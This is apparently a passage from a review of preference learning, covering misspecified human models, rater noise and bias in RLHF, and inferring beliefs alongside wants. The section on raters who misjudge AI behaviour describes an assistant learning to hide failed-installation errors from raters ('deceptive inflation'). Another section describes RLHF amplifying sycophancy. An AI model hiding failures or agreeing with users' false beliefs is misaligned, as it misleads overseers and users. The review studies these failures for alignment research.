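Chan and colleagues also found that biased behavior can reveal more about rewards than rational behavior. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their rewards were. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. A learner given the driver's planning horizon removed about half its uncertainty about the rewards by observing the shortsighted driver, and almost none by observing the other. Someone who always confuses the two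 buttons also reveals as much as someone who knows them, provided the learner's model includes the confusion.

No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions can vary continuously, the inferred rewards can be very wrong even if the learner's model almost exactly matches the person's true behavior. But the proof requires the behavior to differ from the model at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

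They also proved a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between behavior and model

The divergence measures how much the person's choice probabilities differ from those in the learner's model, and c is a positive constant. The result requires, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further does not make the action more attractive again.

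This result does not help the learner in the two-button example, because the model there is badly wrong. The divergence is 2.65 for the person who is confused everywhere, but only about 0.004 for someone who thinks the probability is 0.85 instead of 0.9.

Hong and colleagues tested how a learner's error in inferring rewards depends on the accuracy of its model of the player. They used simple grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They simulated players with biases such as misjudging how strongly the engines push, and trained a program to imitate ten real people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they did not allow properly for gravity. The learner's error fell as its model came closer to how these people played, with no sign that a small mistake in the model caused a large one in the inferred rewards. However,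 the learner had few ways to go wrong, because it had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors a learner can tolerate when it has unlimited data. Using the wrong value of β does no harm, because the learner still correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving. A softmax learner also finds the best way to behave if, in every situation, people take the best action more often than any other. The person who has the buttons confused breaks this condition. But a learner that is wrong about the effects of actions, or about how much people discount future rewards, is not guaranteed to find even the best way to behave.

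That analysis treated two sets of rewards as either equivalent or not, so it could not measure how bad the errors were. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) used a distance that is 0 when two sets of rewards rank all ways of behaving identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. It proved that an arbitrarily small error about the effects of actions, or about discounting, can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more between the true and inferred rewards.

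Some rewards have no effect on behavior under the learner's model. Suppose a person gets a bonus of 100 when the left button produces G and a penalty of 900 when it produces H. If G has a probability of 0.9, the bonus and penalty average out to zero, so a learner that assumes this probability cannot infer from the person's choices whether they exist. If the real probability is 0.91, they are worth 10 on average, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

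Hidden rewards of this kind are possible only if the value of an outcome depends on the button that produced it. In the original two-button example, the value doesn't depend on the button, so a slightly wrong belief caused only a slight error. Skalse and Abate recognize that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the designer would have to be sure that the allowed rewards included the person's real ones.

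They also criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring the error by the numerical distance between rewards. Two sets of tiny rewards can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders. However, their own measure doesn't account for how much the person cares. Confusing a very slight preference for G with a very slight preference for H counts as the worst possible error, although the person would hardly mind. The results suggest that small errors are usually tolerable when the designer knows roughly what form the rewards take, but that there is no general guarantee when the rewards could be almost anything.

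A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. Someone who takes the stairs because the elevator is broken may seem to enjoy stairs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

### Random errors of different sizes

Inference noise grows with the amount of evidence a person has to combine, so β should be lower for harder comparisons. A preference learner with a constant β will treat difficulty as a lack of preference, even if Drugowitsch and colleagues are right that most errors of inference are random.

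A learner that treats every mistake as noise can infer the reverse of a person's preference, even if every error is random. Suppose that response A is 1.5 points better than C, and B is 1 point better than C. A is long and technical, so comparing it with C takes 16 steps of judgment, while comparing B with C takes four. If each step adds noise with a variance of 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in the comparison with A and 1 in the comparison with B. People will choose A over C 77% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. A learner that has seen only these two comparisons will rank B above A, and more data of the same kind will make it more confident.

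Choices between gambles show that consistency depends on more than the difference in value. Sanborn and colleagues give an example of a choice in which one option is better on every count:

- a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10
- a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10

Suppose one gamble is better than another in every respect, and their expected payouts are £5.50 and £4.50. A 55% chance of £10 and a 15% chance of £30 have the same two expected payouts, but the first offers better odds and the second a larger prize. A softmax rule based on expected payouts predicts equally consistent choices in both cases.

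People reverse their choices far less often when one gamble is better in every respect than when the expected payouts are similar. Some reversals occur because people gradually come to prefer safer gambles, but more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent after one analysis accounted for this shift.

Under the softmax rule, the 25% reversal rate for similar payouts implies that β times the difference in value is about 1.8. When one gamble is better than the other on every count, the rates of 5.48% and 2.39% imply that this product is about 3.5 and 4.4. The studies did not match the pairs of gambles for difference in value, so larger differences in the pairs with a clearly better gamble may explain part of this gap.

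Sanborn and colleagues prefer the explanation that people's tastes vary from moment to moment. In their example, the advantage of the better gamble is 0.05 × (u(30) − u(10)), where u(x) is how much someone values £x at that moment. This is positive for anyone who would rather have more money, so changes in taste never reverse the choice. In the other pair, someone will prefer the 55% chance of £10 when they value £30 three times as much as £10, but the 15% chance of £30 when they value it four times as much. This explanation puts the randomness in how people value the options, whereas the softmax rule puts it in the final choice.

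β can also change when the options stay the same. Wang and Wilson's participants chose more variably when they had more choices left in a game, so a learner that fitted a single β to short and long games would have the wrong value for at least one of them.

People who compare chatbot responses are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all the errors were random and equally likely, people would have chosen the response they really preferred 80% of the time. When they had first called one response only "slightly better", they chose the same side in 17 of 29 cases, which is not clearly better than chance. The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons in which people had called one response "much better".

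### Models trained on human ratings

Raters who share a bias cause the same problem as the person who has the buttons confused. Horter and colleagues tested this with a large set of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one, and they simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They used these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response, and then used its scores to train a language model.

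Before this training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. When most raters shared the bias, training reduced this to about 2%, whichever fixed value of β the researchers used. When the raters were evenly split and their ratings canceled out, the model gave the sound answer 47.9% of the time.

Horter and colleagues correct for bias by giving each comparison its own β. Another language model estimates the probability that a bias influenced each rating, and ratings with a higher probability get a lower β. When there are three biased ratings for every sound one, the sound answer scores higher if the β of the sound rating is more than three times that of the biased ones. This method raised the share of sound answers to 67.6%, or 53.5% when biased ratings outnumbered sound ones five to one.

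The improvement comes from information that is not in the ratings. Performance rose by over 80 percentage points for the types of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but barely changed for those it recognized less than 55% of the time. The method also lets a language model decide which of a person's preferences to discount, and the researchers acknowledge that this risks paternalism.

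Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs, may be a real example of a shared bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examined what happens when raters favor agreement. Their analysis assumes unlimited ratings, so random error has no effect. If the softmax rule can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, the learned reward favors agreement on average whenever this quantity is positive:

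average of ln(probability that raters prefer agreement / probability that they prefer correction)

One strong preference can outweigh a majority of mild ones. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in each of nine comparisons, and the correcting response 99% of the time in a tenth. In log-odds, the nine mild preferences add up to +3.6 and the strong one contributes −4.6, so the reward favors correction.

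Training on the reward then amplifies the bias. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with a false belief gets exactly 1 point more reward than every response that corrects it. A model that originally agrees with 30% of false beliefs will agree with 54% after training at strength 1, and with 90% at strength 3.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For about 30–40% of the questions, the reward models scored responses that agreed with the user higher on average than responses that corrected the user. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one increased agreement on these questions and reduced it on the others. This confirms that selecting by score amplifies a reward model's preference for agreement, but it does not show that biased raters caused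 that preference, because a reward model may also favor agreement when it fails to recognize the correct answer.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about distress among raters. Hiring more raters will not average out its effect if they all work under the same distressing conditions. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

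Another problem is that raters' inconsistency may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analyzed two collections of human ratings. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters had only added random noise, removing them should not have moved the averages so far. They may have had no real opinion, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, but they may also have held different views from the other raters, in which case removing them would discard real preferences.

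A rater can be consistent and still use a rating differently from how the designer intended. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test that repeats questions, but a learner that treats their disagreement as noise will average ratings of two different qualities.

### When the noise assumption is harmless

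Treating mistakes as noise works well if people understand their options, their errors are independent, and the errors are about equally large in every comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly require that raters agree on what they are judging, have stable views about it, and answer questions that do not distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one meet these conditions.

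The exact form of the noise then matters little. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) tested a method that assumes softmax noise of a fixed size. The simulated choices had noise of other sizes and shapes, and the results were fairly robust to both mismatches.

Training can also withstand many random errors in the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on language models that learn from automatic checks of their answers instead of human ratings. One model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With all the rewards correct, it rose to 75.85%. But another model collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, so this tolerance varies between models.

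Random errors can even be useful, because under the softmax rule their frequency reveals how strongly a person prefers G. Someone who knew the buttons and never made a mistake would always press left, whether they preferred G slightly or overwhelmingly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that without this rule, if we know only that a person's choices are gradually becoming optimal, we can infer which action they prefer in each situation but, in general, nothing about how they rank the others.

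The learner infers the order of preferences more reliably than their strengths. Suppose that outcomes A, B and C are worth 3, 1 and 0 to someone with a β of 1, who also answers at random a fifth of the time. A learner that compares A with C and B with C, but doesn't account for the random answers, will estimate the values of A and B at about 1.8 and 0.8. The order is correct, but A seems 2.4 times as valuable as B instead of three times. If the learner has to choose for this person between B for certain and a 40% chance of A, it will choose B, although the person would prefer the gamble.

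## Learning what a person believes along with what they want

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A model that treats the delay as random error can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Knowing that people usually underestimate such tasks would resolve the ambiguity. Some preference learners therefore model a person's beliefs and treat as noise only what those beliefs don't explain.

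### Inferring beliefs from a walk to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an early learner of this kind. It takes as input a person's route to a restaurant through a small grid of streets, and uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to every combination of tastes, beliefs about which restaurants are open, susceptibility to temptation, and softmax noise.

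In one example, a man takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. He may have been avoiding a tempting donut shop, or he may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. A liking for noodles best explains his route if he firmly believed the noodle shop was open, but the route is no evidence of whether he likes them if he knew it was closed.

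When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route, their three most likely kinds of explanation matched the model's. In another test, someone ate at a donut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, because temptation could explain the donuts, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought the person preferred the café. These tests show that the model's inferences are similar to an onlooker's, but not whether they are correct, because the diners were fictional and had no real preferences to check.

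### Estimating beliefs where the goal is known

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first estimate how a person thinks the controls work by observing the person do tasks with known goals. They then use this estimate to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown.

Recording where each action led is not enough for the first step, because the person acted on where they expected it to lead. The model assumes that the person values action a in situation s at

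Q(s, a) = average of [reward + γ × value of the next situation]

Here γ discounts the future, and the average uses the person's believed probabilities, which may be wrong. The person then chooses by the softmax rule. A computer searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most probable.

A single task isn't enough to identify these beliefs. If the goal is always the same square of a grid, the belief that every button leads toward that square will explain any sequence of presses. With several goals, one set of beliefs has to account for different behavior. In simulations with 49 possible targets, the estimates became more accurate as the number of targets increased. Beliefs were also much easier to estimate when a simulated user mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere than when the mix-up varied by location.

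An ordinary learner, which assumed that these users understood the buttons, could not infer their rewards. It inferred them accurately when it was given the estimated beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method.

Reddy and colleagues also tested their method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues later used. Each person made 45 landing attempts with assistance and 45 without, spread over nine landing sites. They often crashed without assistance. Their actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower version of the game with weaker forces, so they seemed to underestimate gravity.

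The assistant had no information about where the player wanted to land. Each time the player acted, it calculated where the ship would have gone next if the player's estimated beliefs were correct, then chose the action that would bring the real ship closest to that point. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They made 84 actions a minute instead of 18, and the ship's average speed fell by 30%. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

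The assistant used beliefs estimated from earlier participants. A later fit to each person's own play gave the same result, which suggests that the players shared a mistake, though it may not have been a false belief. Someone who knew the true speed but reacted too slowly could crash in the same way, and Reddy and colleagues note that people may understand the real physics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. The cause hardly matters for landing the ship, but it would matter to an instructor deciding whether to explain the physics. The study also compared the assistant only with no assistance, so a helper that only slowed the ship might have worked too. The test of inferring unknown rewards involved only simulated users.

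### Raters who misjudge what an AI did

Human raters can also have false beliefs about the behavior they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Raters watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behavior.

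Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed such mistakes mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Standard RLHF treats a rating as a judgment of what the AI did, but the rater was judging what they believed it did. Suppose an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages, and the rater sees only a log. The rater values a failed installation at −5 and no attempt at 0 (invented figures). If the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI hid a failure, so they value the empty log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. A visible failure would get −5, so the AI learns that hiding a failure is better than showing it.

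Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for an AI earning better ratings by making people overestimate its performance. The AI may also give up real performance to keep people from underestimating it, for instance by producing long logs that nobody wants to read, which they call overjustification. They proved that if standard training leads to behavior that is worse than the best possible but looks better to raters, the behavior must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

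Lang and colleagues then gave the learner the rater's exact beliefs. This learner found the best behavior in three of four simulated cases where standard RLHF never did, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. Even when the learner knows the rater's beliefs, the ratings may not be enough to work out everything the rater wants. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the AI switched off error messages, so the learner can infer only an average value for the two outcomes. Without this kind of ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

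In practice, nobody could list the probability that a rater assigns to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré suggest describing beliefs by a few features of the behavior instead:

true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × how much the rater likes it)

rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × how much the rater likes it)

Suppose a rater gives a 5 to a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball and moved smoothly, and a 2 to one in which they believe it only moved smoothly. Grasping is then worth 3 to the rater, whatever the hand really did. If the rater always believes that the two features occur together, we can learn only their combined value from the ratings. The ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs vary enough across the videos to cover every combination of features that can occur.

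The learner can use a broader model in place of the rater's exact features, as long as that model can represent every set of values and ratings those features allow and adds no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from large pretrained AI models, but their work is theoretical and includes no experiment with raters.

### Opposite wants, identical choices

Someone who wants G but has the two buttons confused presses exactly as often on each side as someone who wants H and knows the buttons. If a person believes that the left button leads to G with probability q, their choices reveal only the product

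(2q − 1) × β × (G − H)

Reversing both the belief and the preference leaves the product unchanged, and so no number of presses can separate the two explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into behavior, including biases and false beliefs. For any behavior and any set of wants, some planner produces that behavior from those wants, even if only by ignoring them. So even someone who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not rule out any set of wants. Whatever an algorithm then did on the person's behalf could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

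Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. That does not work here, because several absurd explanations are very simple:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and is perfectly irrational.

Each takes barely more words than a description of the behavior itself. A realistic explanation would also have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that the realistic explanation is longer. Their stronger objection is that reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation, so simplicity can't distinguish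 a realistic account from its exact opposite. With the two buttons, the simplest explanation may even be the wrong one, since a person with accurate beliefs is simpler to describe than one with a specific confusion.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. If she wants his money and judges by the cards, she expects to win and calls. But if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges by his confident manner, she expects to lose and also calls. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would show which she wants, but only if the observer already assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

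People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions of this kind. The theorem shows that an algorithm needs them too, but not how strong they have to be.

### What extra information can do

Knowing a person's goal on some tasks is often enough to separate what they believe from what they want. For example, an experimenter could pay someone for every G. If the person keeps pressing the right-hand button, they have probably mixed up the odds, and the learner can use that belief to interpret their unpaid presses. This assumes that the money outweighs the person's other reasons for choosing a button and that they hold the same belief in both settings.

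Even if the learner assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same across tasks, it cannot work out what the person wants from choices alone, because reversing all of the person's wants and the planner together would still fit every choice. The learner must also assume at least one preference, such as a preference for something nearly everyone wants over something nearly everyone avoids.

Researchers could also ask people which button leads to G. An answer is behavior too, so the learner has to assume that people know what they believe and report it honestly. That assumption is reasonable for a question about buttons but less reasonable for general questions about one's own values, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that those answers change with the order of the questions. Players who misjudge a spacecraft's physics may also be unable to put their belief into words.

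*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that preferences can be easier to identify when the person is unsure of the facts, even if the person does not decide optimally. A gardener who says "fox" only when the probability exceeds 75% reveals that wrongly saying "fox" is three times as bad for them as wrongly saying "cat". If every animal were easy to recognize, the gardener's answers would not show how they weigh the two errors. But a gardener who underestimates how common foxes are will also demand stronger evidence before saying "fox", so the learner would still have to know the gardener's beliefs.

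Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data without specifying the biases in advance. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids. Of the first six, one planned optimally, one shortsightedly, one with too much confidence, one with too little, and two in different ways that involve temptation. The other six planned in the same ways but with softmax noise. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each kind's actions from rewards, then used it to infer the rewards from new actions.

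The table gives the reward obtained by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The overconfident person overestimates the probability of each move's most likely result.

| Learner | Average of all 12 | Overconfident, no noise | Optimal planning plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes no mistakes | 67.0% | 87.5% | 8.5% |
| Assumes softmax noise | 79.7% | 70.7% | 90.7% |
| Learns biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 82.1% | 91.4% |
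| Assumes near-optimal planning, then adjusts | 86.4% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| Same, without assuming near-optimal planning | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than either fixed assumption. A learner that assumed nothing about people's goals or competence gained almost nothing (last row), as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For all six kinds of people without noise, an exact planning calculation did better than the network that learned from known rewards. When the person planned optimally, the calculation scored 98.1% and the network 86.9%. Shah and colleagues therefore recommended combining learning from data with what psychologists know about human biases.

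### Mistaking noise for belief

The last column of the table also shows the opposite error. The learner that assumed no mistakes treated every slip as deliberate and obtained only 8.5% of the possible reward. In these grids, mistaking noise for intention was far worse than mistaking overconfidence for noise. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming no mistakes worked well for biased people because they usually still reached the best reward. Someone who confuses two buttons heads for the wrong outcome, so the comparison could come out differently in that case.

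Noise can cause the same error in a flexible model of beliefs. Suppose someone who knows what the buttons do, and presses left 95% of the time, uses the machine once in each of 100 rooms. About five presses will be slips. A model that allows a separate belief for each room can attribute those slips to confusion about the buttons, and an assistant that acts on it will swap the buttons in those rooms. On the next visit, the person will probably press left as usual, which now gives H nine times out of ten.

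Limiting the number of possible beliefs reduces this danger. Reddy and colleagues, for example, described the physics of their game with only seven numbers. Inverse rational control fits an animal's rewards and flawed world model together, and it also depends on how it treats noise. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assumed that sensory noise inside the animal was minor, while Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, modeled it explicitly.

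### Measurements to make before fitting a model

Researchers can estimate how much of a person's behavior is random, and how much comes from false beliefs, before they fit anything. Each possible cause predicts a different pattern of results:

| Cause | Repeat the question | Correct the person's information | Make the judgment longer, with the same difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection noise | Answer sometimes changes | No effect | Consistency stays the same |
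| Inference noise | Answer sometimes changes | No effect | Consistency falls |
| False belief | Answer stays the same | Answer changes | No general prediction |
| Unusual preference | Answer stays the same | No effect | Consistency stays the same |

The person who has the buttons confused in half of the rooms presses left half the time overall, as someone choosing at random would. But on two visits to the same room, they make the same choice 90.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random presses. Repeated visits therefore show that little of the variation is random, but not whether the person is confused or wants different things in different rooms.

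Putting the true odds on each button would help answer that. If the person then presses left everywhere, they wanted G all along. If their choices don't change, they may want H in some rooms, distrust the labels, or be acting out of habit. People may also change their choices just because someone has intervened. Researchers can check for this by labeling buttons that the person already understands.

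The third measurement is harder to make with people who rate AI responses, because a longer response usually differs in quality too. One solution is to keep the responses the same and spread the relevant evidence over more documents.

The causes of variability can also combine. When a person trusts an unreliable source too much, more of its noise ends up in their answers, so correcting their belief about its reliability may make those answers both more accurate and more consistent.

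### How often raters contradict themselves

Recent studies of people judging AI outputs give some idea of how large the random part is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated comparisons after three days chose the same side 68% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they had first called one response "much better". Not all the other answers were reversals, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time.

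In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. In 24 repeated judgments, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. So between a fifth and a third of the scores changed, though some may have moved by only one point.

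Consistency depends heavily on the question. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When judging the overall quality of spoken descriptions of video, an Italian rater scored 0.72 and a German rater 0.80. Kappa was only 0.04 for one type of error, a "contextual gap". All three studies are small, and none gives a rate that applies to raters in general.

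Inconsistent answers may still reflect a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a learner can reasonably use. They distinguish this from having no opinion and from giving answers that depend on a question's wording or the order of the options. A softmax model can't distinguish these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions in different sessions, rewording them and changing their order.

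Comparing these figures with agreement between raters can show whether the raters differ in lasting ways. If all raters had the same preferences and made independent errors, two raters would agree as often as one rater agrees with their own earlier answers. With an error rate of 20%, both figures would be 68%. If different raters agreed only 55% of the time, they would have to differ in some lasting way, such as in their values, beliefs or understanding of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on the cause. If raters have different values, it may be necessary to model each rater's preferences separately, but if they interpret the question differently, the question needs to be improved.

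High agreement doesn't show that raters are right, because people who share a false belief also agree. Every rater of the software assistant might approve of the empty log both times they saw it, until someone showed them the hidden error messages.
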